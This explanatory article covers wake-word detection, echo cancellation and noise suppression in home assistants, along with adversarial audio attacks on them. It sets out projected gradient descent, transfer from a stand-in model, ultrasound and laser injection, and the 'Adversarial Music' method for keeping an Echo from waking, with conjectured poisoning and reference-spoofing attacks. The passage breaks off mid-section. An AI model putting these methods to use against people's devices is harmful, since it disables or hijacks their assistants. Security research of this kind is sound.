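# Adversarial audio against wake-word detection and noise suppression in home assistants

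## How a home assistant decides which sounds to answer

A home assistant is a loudspeaker with built-in microphones that carries out spoken requests, such as playing a song or switching off a lamp. Amazon's Echo, which runs the voice assistant Alexa, is the best known, and Google and Apple make competing devices. The microphones stay on all day, but the device should act only on speech that follows a wake word, such as "Alexa". A small model called the wake-word detector runs continuously on the device to detect this word. Research papers also call this task keyword spotting.

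Adversarial audio is sound designed to make such a model err. Researchers have made music that keeps an Echo from waking and quiet noise that makes noise-suppression software output gibberish. The effect of such a sound depends on which part of the device it reaches and whether a later part can correct the error.

### From the microphone to the cloud

Suppose someone in a living room says "Alexa, what time is it?" while the Echo is playing a song and a television is on. Each of its microphones picks up a mixture of the voice, the song, the television and the reflections of all three from the walls. The newest Echo Dot, on sale since October 2026, has four microphones (Schock, *Neuer Echo Dot und Echo Studio mit Kamera*, 2026).

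A device with several microphones can use beamforming. A voice reaches each microphone at a slightly different moment, so the device can delay the signals and add them together to strengthen sound from one direction and weaken the rest. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026), which describes a design for voice assistants, specifies at least two microphones and lists television, speech from an adjacent room and ventilation noise among the sounds this step suppresses. Beamforming helps less if the television is directly behind the talker, because both sounds then come from the same direction.

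The device uses echo cancellation to remove the song it is playing from the microphone signal. It has an exact copy of what it sends to its loudspeaker, and it continually estimates how the loudspeaker and the room alter that sound on the way to the microphones. It then subtracts the estimated echo from the microphone signal. If y is the microphone signal, x the song and h the estimated path, the remaining signal is y − h ∗ x, where ∗ (convolution) applies the path's delays and reflections to the song. According to Amazon's *Audio Hardware Configurations*, guidance for other companies that build Alexa into their products, some echo typically remains because of distortion in the system and the acoustics of the room. This is called residual echo. Echo cancellation cannot remove the television's sound because the device has no copy of it.

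Some devices then apply noise suppression, a model or filter that takes noisy audio and outputs an estimate of the clean speech. Amazon tells outside manufacturers to use only linear processing on the input, without traditional noise reduction or automatic gain control. By contrast, *The era of open voice assistants has arrived* (2024), from the open-source home-automation project Home Assistant, lists automatic gain control, echo cancellation and the removal of stationary noise, such as a steady hum, among the features of its $59 voice device. Amazon (2026) says that on-device AI in the new Echo Dot "filters out background noise" but doesn't name the method. The method matters because an attack on a noise-suppression model threatens only an assistant that has one.

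The cleaned-up sound now reaches the wake-word detector. Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018) describes a short buffer in temporary memory that the device continuously overwrites, so the detector always has the most recent sound. Kumatani, Panchapagesan and colleagues at Amazon described one detector around 2017 in *Direct Modeling of Raw Audio with DNNs for Wake Word Detection*. It cuts the audio into 25-millisecond frames, with a new frame starting every 10 milliseconds. A neural network with roughly a million parameters processes each frame together with its neighbours. It estimates how well the frame fits each successive sound in the wake word and two catch-all categories, other speech and non-speech. A hidden Markov model then searches for a run of frames that passes through the wake word's sounds in order, and the detector fires when such a run reaches the end.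 The Echo models on sale today may well work differently.

A detector this small makes mistakes, so manufacturers add a second check. When an Echo detects the wake word, it starts streaming audio to Amazon's servers, where a larger model checks the same sound. The stream ends if that model finds no wake word. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* call this "cloud verification", and its *Functional Requirements for AVS Products* require other makers of voice-activated Alexa devices to support it. Apple describes a longer series of checks for Siri. A low-power detector runs constantly, a checker re-examines anything it flags, another model tests whether the enrolled user spoke, and a final one analyses the whole utterance to catch false triggers.

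The cloud check can overrule a false detection, but it can't catch a wake word that the device's detector missed, because the device sends nothing in that case. A sound that keeps the detector from recognizing the wake word is therefore enough to stop the assistant from responding. *Jarvis* (2026), which describes an agent for meetings, also pairs a first detector with a verifier, and adds a fallback that searches the running transcript for "hey agent" in case both missed it. That works in a meeting where software is already transcribing everyone. In a home, it would mean transcribing all conversation, which the wake word exists to avoid.

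Speech recognition, which converts the request into text, comes last. On an Echo it happens in the cloud, and the audio sent there includes a fraction of a second from before the wake word, as Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* explains. Most Echos have always sent the recordings that follow a wake word to the cloud. TechRadar's *No, Amazon isn't changing how all Echos process your voice requests* identifies just three models that could turn speech into text themselves. They did so only for owners who had chosen a particular setting, and they still sent the text to Amazon. Reid (2025), in *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent*, reported that Alexa devices would send all audio recordings to the cloud from 28 March of that year. This meant only the recordings that follow a wake word, a point that press coverage left somewhat unclear.

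A current Echo detects its wake word on the device, and the newest Echo Dot also filters background noise there. Verification and speech recognition run on Amazon's servers, though some Echo models can handle a few requests themselves, such as switching lights, when the internet connection fails. Home Assistant's device also detects its wake word locally. *Next iteration of our Voice Assistant is here* (Home Assistant, 2025) mentions three small models running at once, one for voice activity, one for "Okay Nabu" and one for "Stop". Owners of the device can run speech recognition on a computer at home or pay for a cloud service.

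Newer assistants also accept requests without a wake word for short periods. Amazon's Follow Up Mode, which switches on when a customer joins Alexa+, accepts further requests after a reply, and Amazon says it can mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a request. The microphone on Google's speaker also "stays open briefly after a response" (Chen and Alexander, *Meet the new Google Home Speaker, built for Gemini*, 2026). During those seconds, background sound can reach the speech recogniser without first passing a wake-word detector. Google released an update in June 2026 that was meant partly to filter background speech better, according to Android Authority's *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* (2026).

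### Signal-to-noise ratio and the two errors

Engineers express how badly noise covers speech as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the wanted sound relative to the unwanted sound:

SNR in decibels = 10 · log₁₀(power of speech ÷ power of noise)

Because decibels are logarithmic, subtracting the noise level from the speech level gives the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Speech that reaches the microphone at 60 dB against music at 70 dB has an SNR of −10 dB, so the speech has one tenth of the music's power. At 0 dB the two are equal. The ratio depends on the levels at the microphone, so it drops as the talker walks away from the device, even if the music's volume stays the same.

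Even modest noise lowers the recognition rate. Espressif's *Test Method and Test Report* describes a test in which the chip maker played speech at 59 dBA (decibels weighted to match human hearing) to one of its own systems. The recognition rate was 91.5% in quiet and 78.25% with white noise at 55 dBA, when the speech still had about two and a half times the power of the noise.

A wake-word detector can miss a wake word that somebody spoke (a false reject) or wake the device when nobody spoke it (a false accept). The same Espressif tests recorded one false accept in twelve hours of music and one in twelve hours of news. The detector gives each sound a score, and the device wakes when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. If a clear "Alexa" scores 0.95, a mumbled one from the kitchen 0.6, and the name "Alexander" on the radio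 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 wakes the device for all three. A threshold of 0.8 shuts out the radio but also the person in the kitchen, and no threshold gets all three right. Apple describes the same trade-off for "Hey Siri".

For this reason, a single accuracy figure is of little use in judging a detector. Alexa certification measures both error rates (Berol, 2022, *Measuring Acoustic Performance of Voice Assistance*). Amazon's public claims are harder to interpret. At the launch of the Echo Dot Max in 2025, Amazon said its new chip improved wake-word detection "by over 50%", but in a later press release it gave the figure as "nearly 50%". It did not specify in either case which error fell or in what conditions. Kumatani and colleagues scaled their published false-accept rates by an undisclosed factor because they considered the information sensitive. Outsiders who test an Echo therefore have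 to measure its normal behaviour themselves before they can claim that a crafted sound made it worse.

### Four meanings of ignoring a sound

An assistant that "ignores loud sounds" may be doing any of four things, and an attack on one may not affect the others.

Robustness can mean that the device still detects the wake word under noise, such as when somebody calls "Alexa" over a loud television. Beamforming and echo cancellation help by raising the signal-to-noise ratio before the audio reaches the detector, and engineers train the detector on speech mixed with noise. If the device misses the wake word, the error is called a false reject.

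A detector must also avoid waking to noise alone. A slammed door should match the non-speech category better than it matches the opening sound of "Alexa", and when it doesn't, the result is a false accept. Counting false accepts isn't enough to judge a detector, because one that never fired would have none but would miss every wake word.

Noise removal changes the audio that later stages receive, but does not itself determine whether the device wakes. Echo cancellation removes unwanted sound using a known copy of it, whereas a noise-suppression model relies on what it learned from examples of noisy and clean speech. When a noise-suppression model fails, it typically damages the speech, so the device wakes but receives a garbled request.

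Finally, a device may reject a wake word that comes from a known recording. When a television advertisement containing the word "Alexa" wakes a device, the detector has correctly detected the word, but Amazon still counts this as a "false wake". Adjusting the detector's threshold will not help much, because an actor's clear "Alexa" may score higher than the owner's. The device or the cloud has to recognise the recording, which it can do with an audio fingerprint, a short string of bits computed from the sound.

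The models are not trained to reject a sound for being loud, since a shouted "Alexa" should still wake the device. The baseline detector that Kumatani and colleagues describe removes much of the information about volume. It takes the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band, so turning up the volume adds the same constant to every band, and then subtracts a running average, which removes most of that constant. Owners can also set supported Echo models to react to some loud noises, such as a smoke alarm or breaking glass, which the device detects by acoustic pattern, much as it detects the wake word. Loud music interferes with detection by masking the speech or overloading the microphone.

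### Sounds computed to cause errors

An adversarial perturbation is a sound computed to make a model err when added to its input. It can cause far more errors than ordinary noise of the same power, which covers speech indiscriminately. The idea came from image recognition, where researchers got a classifier to mistake a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. Digital Trends' *Your Alexa speaker can be hacked with malicious audio tracks. And lasers* (2019) describes that example and an early attack on the Echo.

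The most direct way to compute a perturbation is a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full access to the model, including its gradients. A gradient indicates, for every sample of the audio, whether nudging it up or down would increase the model's error. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small step many times:

δₜ₊₁ = Π[ δₜ + α · sign( ∇L( f(x + δₜ), y ) ) ]

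Here x is the original recording, say of someone speaking the wake word, and δₜ is the perturbation after t steps. The model f classifies their sum, and the loss L measures how far its output is from the correct answer y, "wake word present". The gradient ∇L, taken with respect to the perturbation, gives the direction in which the loss grows, and α is the step size. Π then returns the perturbation to the allowed set. If no sample may exceed 0.01 of full scale and a step has pushed one to 0.013, Π puts it back to 0.01. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer replaces y with that answer and subtracts the gradient term instead of adding it.

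An attacker without access to a commercial detector's weights can train or borrow a similar model and compute a perturbation on it that may also work against the commercial detector. This method, called transfer, sometimes succeeds because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses, but only a test on the device can confirm that a given perturbation works.

Π can keep the perturbation below a psychoacoustic masking threshold instead of simply capping its volume. A loud sound masks a quieter one close to it in frequency and time, which is also why MP3 files can leave out part of the music. An attacker who stays below this threshold can add a good deal of energy that people will not notice.

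Most of these calculations take place on digital files, where the perturbation is added to the speech exactly as computed. An attack on a device in someone's home has to work over the air, after a loudspeaker plays it and a microphone picks it up. Each room alters sound differently. A room impulse response describes this effect and is roughly what the microphone would record if the source emitted a single sharp click, with the direct sound first and then the reflections. Convolving a recording with this response simulates playing it in that room. Attackers therefore optimise a perturbation over many simulated rooms at once, so that its effect does not depend on one room's layout. They usually cannot predict what the victim will say or when, so they also need a universal perturbation, one that works on many different utterances.

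Other attacks exploit the microphone hardware. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Roy, Shen and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that reached 25 feet using ultrasound, which the microphone's own distortion turns into an audible-band signal. Digital Trends reports that a laser flickering in the pattern of speech injected commands from up to 360 feet. In both cases, the trained models correctly recognise a command that nobody in the room spoke. The flaw is in the microphone, so retraining the wake-word detector would not remove it.

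## Training Alexa's wake-word detector to work over loud music

Music from an Echo's own loudspeaker is much harder to handle than sound from a television across the room, because the loudspeaker sits a few centimetres from the microphones. The television may reach them at about the same level as a person speaking from the sofa. Apple's *Optimizing Siri on HomePod in Far‑Field Settings* puts the device's own playback, as picked up by its microphones, at up to 30 to 40 dB above the user's speech. At those levels, the speech has between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the music's power. No detector can work under those conditions, so echo cancellation has to remove most of the music first, and the detector has to work despite what remains.

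### Why echo cancellation leaves some of the music behind

The subtraction y − h ∗ x works only if the path from the loudspeaker to the microphone is linear. A linear path can delay, weaken or strengthen each frequency in the music, but it can't create new ones. Air and walls behave this way, but a small loudspeaker at high volume adds frequencies that weren't in the music. If the song contains a 100 Hz bass note and the amplifier clips the peaks of the wave, the clipped wave also has energy at 300 Hz, 500 Hz and so on, in the range of speech. The device's copy of the note has no energy at those frequencies, so no choice of h can remove them.

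Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Why Not Put a Microphone Near the Loudspeaker?*, measured how distortion affects echo cancellation in simulated rooms. A linear canceller reduced the echo by 12.4 dB, to about a seventeenth of its original power, under one set of distortions, but by only 7.7 dB, to about a sixth, under another set that included clipping. A neural canceller trained only on the first set reduced the echo by 73.5 dB on that set and by 36.2 dB on the second.

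Those figures come from passages in which only the loudspeaker was playing. When a wake word is spoken over music, the two sounds overlap, and in that case the neural canceller's output had a signal-to-distortion ratio of just 4.1 dB, or 3.1 dB under the unfamiliar distortion. To improve this, Zhao and Wang add a second microphone 5 to 20 cm from the loudspeaker, which records the music after the loudspeaker has distorted it. Their best system with this microphone reached 4.8 dB under the unfamiliar distortion, but they did not connect it to a wake-word detector.

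The canceller also needs its copy of the music to line up with the echo, which is difficult with a wireless loudspeaker. *Asynchronous Acoustic Echo Cancellation over Wireless Channels*, from Amazon, describes links that drop pieces of audio, which changes the offset between the copy and the echo while the music plays.

Apple found that linear echo cancellation on the HomePod left residual echo 10 to 20 dB above the speech at loud volumes, so it added a neural network that estimates which parts of the signal contain speech and steers a filter to suppress the rest. Yang's *Multilayer Adaptation Based Complex Echo Cancellation and Voice Enhancement* describes a system from Amazon's Lab126 with a nonlinear canceller and a separate stage for residual echo. Outside manufacturers who follow Amazon's advice to keep their processing linear have no residual echo stage, so their detectors receive whatever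 the linear canceller leaves.

### Mixing music into the training speech

Raju, Panchapagesan and colleagues (2018), in *Data Augmentation for Robust Keyword Spotting under Playback Interference*, trained Amazon's detector on corrupted speech without changing the echo canceller. They started with 3,000 hours of fairly clean recordings from distant microphones and made two corrupted copies of the whole set, one mixed with popular songs and the other with sound from films and television. Before mixing, they convolved each piece of interfering audio with an impulse response measured in a real room.

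Training of this kind minimises an average loss:

minimise over θ:  E[ L( f_θ(s + α · n), y ) ]

Here s is a speech recording, y is its correct label, n is a piece of noise and α is the gain applied to the noise. The detector f has weights θ, and E is the average over random draws of speech, noise and gain. The loss L is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gives to the correct answer. When the wake word is present, the loss is about 0.1 if the detector gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1.

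Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the training program draws a batch of random mixtures, calculates how the loss on them depends on the weights, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Projected gradient descent instead changes the sound and keeps the weights fixed. Raju and colleagues reused the clean recordings' labels for the corrupted copies, so the network had to learn to produce the same output with and without the music.

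The gain follows from the SNR that the engineer wants:

α = √( Σs² ÷ Σn² ) · 10^(−SNR/20)

The square root scales the noise to the same power as the speech, and the second factor sets the ratio. The exponent has 20 where the decibel formula has 10 because α multiplies the amplitude, and power grows with the square of amplitude. If speech and noise start with equal power and the target is −5 dB, α is 10^0.25, or about 1.78, and the noise ends up with 3.16 times the power of the speech. If the noise starts with four times the power of the speech, the square root is 0.5 and α is about 0.89 at the same target. With equal starting powers and a target of 20 dB, α is 0.1.

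Raju and colleagues compared training mixtures with signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) drawn evenly from 0 to 40 dB with mixtures drawn from −20 to 40 dB. The wider range helped more when the device was playing but made the detector worse when it was not, so they kept the 0 to 40 dB range. Half of the mixtures in that range have an SNR of 20 dB or more, at which the music has at most a hundredth of the speech's power. The music is therefore quiet compared with the residual echo that Apple describes for the HomePod, although that is a different device.

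Raju and colleagues compared the detectors by plotting false rejects against false accepts and measuring the area under the curve, where a smaller area is better. On recordings made during playback, after echo cancellation, the area was 0.170 for the detector trained on clean speech, 0.102 for the one trained with film and television sound, and 0.089 for the one trained with music, which is 47.6% lower than with clean speech. False rejects fell by around 30 to 45% over a range of false-accept rates. The method also helped on recordings that had not gone through echo cancellation, and it needs no extra resources on the device because the detector's size doesn't change.

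Raju and colleagues say their false-accept rates are overestimates, because their test data included only utterances that had woken a device. This selection presumably also excluded wake words that devices had missed entirely, which are the kind of errors loud music would cause. The improvement is probably real, but the tests may be a poor measure of performance in the hardest cases.

Noise outside the training collection is another weak point. In *A Novel Loss Function and Training Strategy for Noise-Robust Keyword Spotting*, López-Espejo, Tan and Jensen (2021) trained detectors on noisy speech and tested them on kinds of noise left out of training. Their alternative loss, which pushes different keywords further apart inside the network, improved accuracy on the unfamiliar noise by around 12% relative to ordinary training on noisy speech. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech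 Command Recognition Models to Noise*, Baranger and Maison (2025) found that noise-aware training improved robustness only in some configurations.

A detector with a low average error can also fail completely on rare mixtures. If one mixture in a million makes it miss the wake word, that failure barely changes the average, so training does little to correct it, but an attacker looks for that mixture. The review *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (2025) lists adversarial training among the methods for making detectors robust. In adversarial training, engineers compute harmful perturbations and add them to the training data, whereas Raju and colleagues drew their interference at random.

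### Learning not to wake to noise alone

The average also has to include recordings whose correct label is "no wake word". A detector trained on noise only underneath speech may treat noise alone as speech. For example, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Normalise or condition?*, built a detector for ten spoken drone commands, such as "up" and "stop", with the microphone mounted on the drone. A network trained on clean speech scored 98% on clean clips but labelled every clip of pure rotor noise as a command. Training with general background noise cut the share mislabelled to 43.1%, and training with the rotor noise of a different drone cut it to 3.6%.

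The detector trained on rotor noise still reacted to other sounds. In real recordings with the drone running, it fired about 27 times an hour on noises such as knocks, alarms and crying, compared with roughly once an hour on rotor noise alone. It fired 143 times an hour on nearby speech, though some of that speech contained command words. After the researchers added environmental sounds and overlapping non-command words to the training, the rate fell to 15 for noises and 66 for speech. The extra training also raised false triggers on single non-command words from 3.8 to 6.2 per hundred. The command words "up" and "go" are far more common in ordinary talk than "Alexa", so these rates don't apply to a home assistant. Lin and colleagues conclude that the drone needs a wake word.

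The most useful negative examples for a wake word are often words that sound like it. In *Exploring the application of synthetic audio in training keyword spotters*, Werchniak, Barra Chicote and colleagues describe how Amazon can assemble training data for a new wake word, using "Alexa" as the test case. They took 730,127 positive examples from customer recordings in which people had woken the device with another word and then mentioned "Alexa" in passing. The 718,598 negatives came from one day of customer traffic with no "Alexa" in the transcripts.

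They then added synthetic speech. In one set, half the negative examples began with a similar-sounding word such as "Alaska", "election" or "unacceptable", and the program mixed in room reflections and background noise. The best blend of real speech and speech from about 90,000 synthetic voices reduced the area under the error curve by 11.3%. Synthetic speech alone made the detector worse. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the negative examples from that of the extra voices.

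Amazon has also changed how the detector represents everything that isn't the wake word. In *Monophone-based Background Modeling for Two-stage On-device Wake Word Detection*, Wu, Panchapagesan and colleagues (2018) modelled background speech as individual speech sounds, which gives the search more specific alternatives to "Alexa" than a single catch-all category would.

### Telling the network that the device is playing

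A detector trained on mixed data has to infer from the sound alone whether it contains residual echo, even though the device's playback status is already available. In 2020, Liu, Abhyankar and colleagues, in *Metadata-Aware End-to-End Keyword Spotting*, added this status to Amazon's detector as an extra input with two values, playback and non-playback. They had compared the average sound features of 50,000 wake-word recordings and found a clear shift between the two conditions.

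The network turns the flag into a short list of numbers and uses them in two places. One is batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales the signals inside a network:

output = γ · (F − mean) ÷ √(variance + ε) + β

F is a value inside the network, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Normally γ and β are fixed after training, but here they depend on the flag, so a single network has one tuning for playback and another for silence. The numbers also go directly into the last layers, which make the final decision.

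The training set had 9.2 million recordings made during playback and 25.5 million made without it, and Liu and colleagues tested on a further 2.26 million. At the same rate of false wakes, the false-reject figure during playback fell from 1.23 to 1.05, a relative improvement of 14.63%. Amazon disguised its true operating figures, so the relative change is more informative than the values. Adding the flag only to the last layers lowered the figure to 1.06, which is nearly the whole gain. Without playback, the best playback model scored 1.20, the same as the original. Liu and colleagues suspect that the original network was already well fitted to that condition, which made up about three quarters of its training data.

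A two-valued flag is crude because it has the same value for a whispered audiobook and for dance music at full volume, and it stays off when the noise comes from a television. Liu and colleagues list volume and device type as inputs to add later.

### Giving the classifier the playback signal

The device can give the network the copy of the playback that it already uses for echo cancellation. In *Implicit Acoustic Echo Cancellation for Keyword Spotting and Device-Directed Speech Detection*, Cornell, Balestri and Sénéchal (2021) gave the classifier both this reference signal and the microphone signal. The network then only has to decide whether the sound that the reference doesn't account for contains a wake word, without reconstructing clean speech.

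The training method is simple and rather clever. The program picks two recordings at random, a target and an interferer, without looking at their labels. It delays the interferer, mixes it into the target and also supplies it to the network as the reference. The label of the mixture is the target's label:

L( f_θ(target + α · delayed interferer, interferer), label of target )

If the interferer is a real customer saying a command and the target is dishwasher noise, the correct answer is "no command", even though the mixture contains one. The network can get this right only by detecting that the command is also in the reference.

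The playback reference matters because a network without it learns a worse solution. Cornell and colleagues trained such a network on simulated playback in a male synthetic voice called Matthew, then tested it with playback in Alexa's usual female voice. The network hardly improved during playback, and when the device was silent, its false rejects rose from 18.9% to 20.2%. Most of the test speakers were men, and the network had apparently begun to reject male voices as if they were the device's own.

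Their main test was of a model that decides whether speech without a wake word is meant for the device, as in the follow-up mode described earlier, rather than of a wake-word detector. They trained the model on 465,000 customer utterances, then recorded ten people giving commands while an Echo Show 10 was speaking. False rejects fell from 34.8% to 15.0% during playback and from 18.9% to 18.1% without it. Amazon withheld the false-accept rates at which it measured these error rates. The test recordings are half of a collection that lasts about two and three-quarter hours.

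Much of the gain came from handling the delay of up to about 200 milliseconds that the device's software buffers introduce between the reference and its echo. When the network combined the two signals at its first layer, which covers only 5 frames of context, the false-reject rate was 25.8%. Combining them at a deeper layer with 28 frames of context, which is longer than the delay, lowered the rate to 16.5%. Using the reference to compute a mask, a set of values between 0 and 1 that turn down parts of the microphone signal inside the network, lowered it further to 15.0%. When nothing is playing, the device skips the mask to save computation.

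Cornell and colleagues tested spoken keywords separately, using 35 short words from a public dataset. They mixed in music or synthetic speech at −12 to 3 dB, a range they describe as consistent with real Alexa devices. They deliberately made the synthetic speech difficult by including the keywords in it.

| Microphone signal goes to | Accuracy, no playback | Accuracy over music | Accuracy over speech | Operations per decision during playback |
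|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 93.35% | 75.01% | 61.71% | 242,000 |
| Adaptive linear canceller, then classifier | 93.77% | 78.95% | 63.13% | 243,000 |
| Linear filter computed with hindsight, then classifier | 94.20% | 79.52% | 71.52% | not given |
| Neural canceller, then classifier | 94.46% | 83.55% | 83.81% | 15 million |
| Classifier with reference signal and mask | 94.97% | 84.22% | 83.79% | 367,000 |

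The classifier with the reference matches the neural canceller with about a fortieth of the computation, which is a strong reason to use it in a device that listens all day. The comparison with linear filters is less convincing. Cornell and colleagues treat the hindsight filter as roughly the best that linear methods could do. But its 512 samples cover only 32 milliseconds, while the simulated rooms reverberate for 200 to 600, so a longer filter might have scored higher. The simulated echo also has no loudspeaker distortion, so the table doesn't show how any of the methods would handle clipping.

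### What newer work has changed

Mixing interference into the training speech is still normal practice. Chi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection*, trained an Apple model on 2,700 hours of speech with added room responses and residual echo. Their contribution was to train a model of about 5 million parameters to imitate a speech recogniser of 79 million. In the better of two designs, the equal error rate (where the false-reject and false-accept rates match) for the phrase "Hey Agent" fell from 1.57% to 1.05%.

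The music that Raju and colleagues mixed in only approximated residual echo. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a closer approximation in *Directional Speech Recognition with Full-Duplex Capability*. They simulated playback on Meta's smart glasses, ran it through the echo canceller, and used the result for 15% of the data in a final round of training. With the speech 5 dB below the echo, the word error rate for the wearer's conversation partner fell from 18.0% to 13.4%. Without playback, it fell from 10.4% to 10.0%. They were training a speech recogniser, but a wake-word team could use the same method.

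None of the three Amazon designs has any special information about a television, but having several microphones can help. *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (Saladukha, Koriabkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a noise canceller for a Yandex smart speaker with seven microphones. It treats whatever the device heard more than a second before the wake word as noise and suppresses sound from that direction. In a laboratory, with noise from a loudspeaker two metres away and an SNR of −15 dB, the detector missed 71.2% of wake words on the raw signal and 2.8% on the cleaned one.

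On recordings from real customers, however, using the cleaned signal alone raised false rejects from 7.5% to 8.8%, at a rate of one false accept in ten hours. This is probably because people often say something just before the wake word, and the canceller then treats their speech as noise. Saladukha and colleagues gave the detector both signals and added a small network to weigh them against each other, which reduced false rejects to 5.5%. Doubling the size of the ordinary detector had reduced them only to 7.0%.

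Lin and colleagues found much the same with their drone. They estimated the rotor noise level in each frequency band from the preceding two seconds and compared two ways of using the estimate. Subtracting it from the input led to 7.7 false alarms an hour, compared with 0.8 for the plain detector at the same threshold, because subtraction also removes the evidence that separates a faint word from no word. Supplying the estimate as a second input kept false alarms at about one an hour. With both detectors limited to one false alarm an hour and speech 10 dB below the noise, the detector with the second input caught 59.7% of commands and the plain detector caught about 52%.

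This estimate contains more information than the playback flag, because it describes how much noise there is and at which frequencies, whatever the source. But when the rotors changed speed just before a command, the detectors that used the estimate lost 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy until it adjusted. Music changes level constantly, so the method may work better with steady noise, such as a fan, than with music.

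Meanwhile, research on echo cancellation has moved towards systems that tolerate a poor reference signal. *A Small-footprint Acoustic Echo Cancellation Solution for Mobile Full-Duplex Speech Interactions* (2025) describes training a canceller on reference signals that are shifted by up to 20 milliseconds and partly blanked out. In *E2E-AEC*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2026) present a neural canceller from Alibaba that needs neither a linear stage nor a separate estimate of the delay. Cornell and colleagues reported their advantage over a neural canceller in 2021, so it would need measuring again against systems like these.

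### What each design takes on trust

Training on mixtures relies on the noise collection resembling what the device will hear. Popular songs and television cover much of what it ordinarily hears, but not music computed to defeat the detector, which researchers later used to keep an Echo from waking. A person who could add recordings to the collection might also train the detector to miss "Alexa" whenever a particular jingle is playing, but none of the work described here tests this conjecture.

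Liu and colleagues tested their detector only with correct flags. If somebody got an Echo to play a silent track in a quiet room, the flag would presumably be set to "playback" and the network would use the wrong tuning. This might cause many false rejects, but that is also conjecture, and the effect could well be small because the flag made little difference overall.

The reference signal gives an attacker more opportunities, because the classifier has learned to ignore whatever matches it. Someone who controls what the device plays, for instance over Bluetooth, might play a quiet imitation of the owner saying "Alexa" to make the classifier dismiss the real owner's voice as echo. Cornell and colleagues' training may already protect against this, since it often uses one customer's speech as the reference and another's as the target, but it rarely if ever pairs two recordings of the same person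 saying the same word at the same moment. The training also used delays of only 150 to 200 milliseconds. A wireless loudspeaker with a longer delay might leave the classifier unable to match the echo to its source, and the device could then wake to its own output. Both ideas are also untested conjectures.

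## The background music that stopped an Amazon Echo from waking

In *Adversarial Music* (2019), Li, Qu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, Stanford and Bosch used a computer to compose guitar-like music to keep an Amazon Echo from waking. When they played it from a laptop in a home, the Echo missed most of the times people nearby said "Alexa". Popular guitar music at the same volume had almost no effect. Echo cancellation didn't help because the music didn't come from the Echo itself.

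### Why the researchers chose the wake-word detector

The speech recogniser in the cloud, though the obvious target, looked hard to attack. Li and colleagues tried perturbations from several earlier studies on Alexa and Siri, and both assistants still transcribed the speech correctly. Amazon also retrains its cloud models often, once a week according to Li, Chen and Zhang (2019) in *Adversarial Music*, an earlier report for a university course. A perturbation that works on one week's model may fail on the next.

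The wake-word detector changes less often. It has to be small enough to run on the device, Amazon finds it harder to update, and Amazon's engineers had published papers describing its design. If the detector misses a wake word, the cloud can't correct the error.

Security researchers call this a denial-of-service attack, meaning that it stops a service from working without taking control of it. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published three reviews of *Adversarial Music* (2019). One reviewer said the attack might be "low-stakes" because it can't issue commands or invade anyone's privacy. The same reviewer suspected that the researchers had first tried to cause false accepts as well as missed wake words, and dropped false accepts when they proved difficult. False accepts would have been less interesting anyway, because anyone can wake an Echo by playing a recording of "Alexa".

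### Building a stand-in from Amazon's papers

Li and colleagues had no access to the Echo's model, so they built their own version from a design that Amazon's engineers published in 2018. Four layers extract features from each short frame of audio, a narrow layer compresses them, a window joins neighbouring frames together, and six more layers decide whether the wake word is present. The layers are of a type called highway layers:

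output = T(h) · F(h) + C(h) · h

Here h is the layer's input and F(h) is a set of new features computed from it. T and C are gates, also computed from h, with values between 0 and 1. If T is close to 0 and C is close to 1, the layer passes its input through almost unchanged, which makes a network with many layers easier to train.

They first trained the network on large collections of telephone conversations and talks, then adapted it to the wake word using recordings of ten people saying "Alexa" ten times each. They made twenty versions of every recording by changing its speed, tempo and volume, which gave them 2,000 examples from only 100 original recordings, far fewer than Amazon's engineers had. The background sound and the examples of other speech came from LJ Speech, a collection in which one woman reads books aloud.

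The researchers compared the stand-in with the real Echo using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of spoken wake words that the detector catches).

F1 = 2 · precision · recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The Echo had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.92, which gives an F1 of 0.925. The stand-in had an F1 of 0.934 when people spoke to it and 0.955 on digital files. Li and colleagues expected the two models to have similar gradients because their design and performance were similar. But two detectors can make the same number of errors on ordinary speech and still fail on different sounds, so the scores alone are weak evidence that an attack will transfer.

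### Limiting the attack to notes

An ordinary digital perturbation can change every audio sample independently, and the result usually sounds like hiss. Li and colleagues instead made the computer work through a synthesiser. It used the Karplus–Strong algorithm, which imitates a plucked string:

y[n] = γ · ( y[n − D] + y[n − D + 1] ) ÷ 2

The algorithm starts with D random numbers, which represent the pluck. Each later sample is the average of two neighbouring samples from one vibration earlier, multiplied by a decay factor γ slightly below 1. The delay D sets the pitch. At 16,000 samples per second, a 110 Hz note needs a delay of about 145 samples. Averaging neighbours smooths out rapid changes first, so the note starts bright and mellows, as it does on a guitar.

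The computer could change the pitch and volume of each note but not its duration. Pitches had to stay between 27.5 and 4,186 Hz, the range of a piano. A melody of ten notes therefore has twenty adjustable numbers, while one second of unrestricted audio at the same sampling rate has 16,000. Every step of the synthesiser is differentiable, so the researchers could calculate how a small change to each note would affect the detector's error. They then used projected gradient descent to adjust the notes directly, moving any pitch or volume that left its permitted range back into it.

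In the course report, Li and colleagues compared music with unrestricted noise on digital files. The noise lowered the stand-in's F1 from 0.98 to 0.32, and the music lowered it to 0.11. The music's advantage is odd because an unrestricted search could in principle find anything the synthesiser can play. The noise may have had a tighter limit on its volume, or the search may have stopped at a poor solution. Li and colleagues preferred music because the noise didn't work over the air, and because people would notice a constant noise at a fixed frequency and look for its source.

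### Preparing the music for a real room

The final calculation looks for one melody that causes a large average error over many recordings and rooms:

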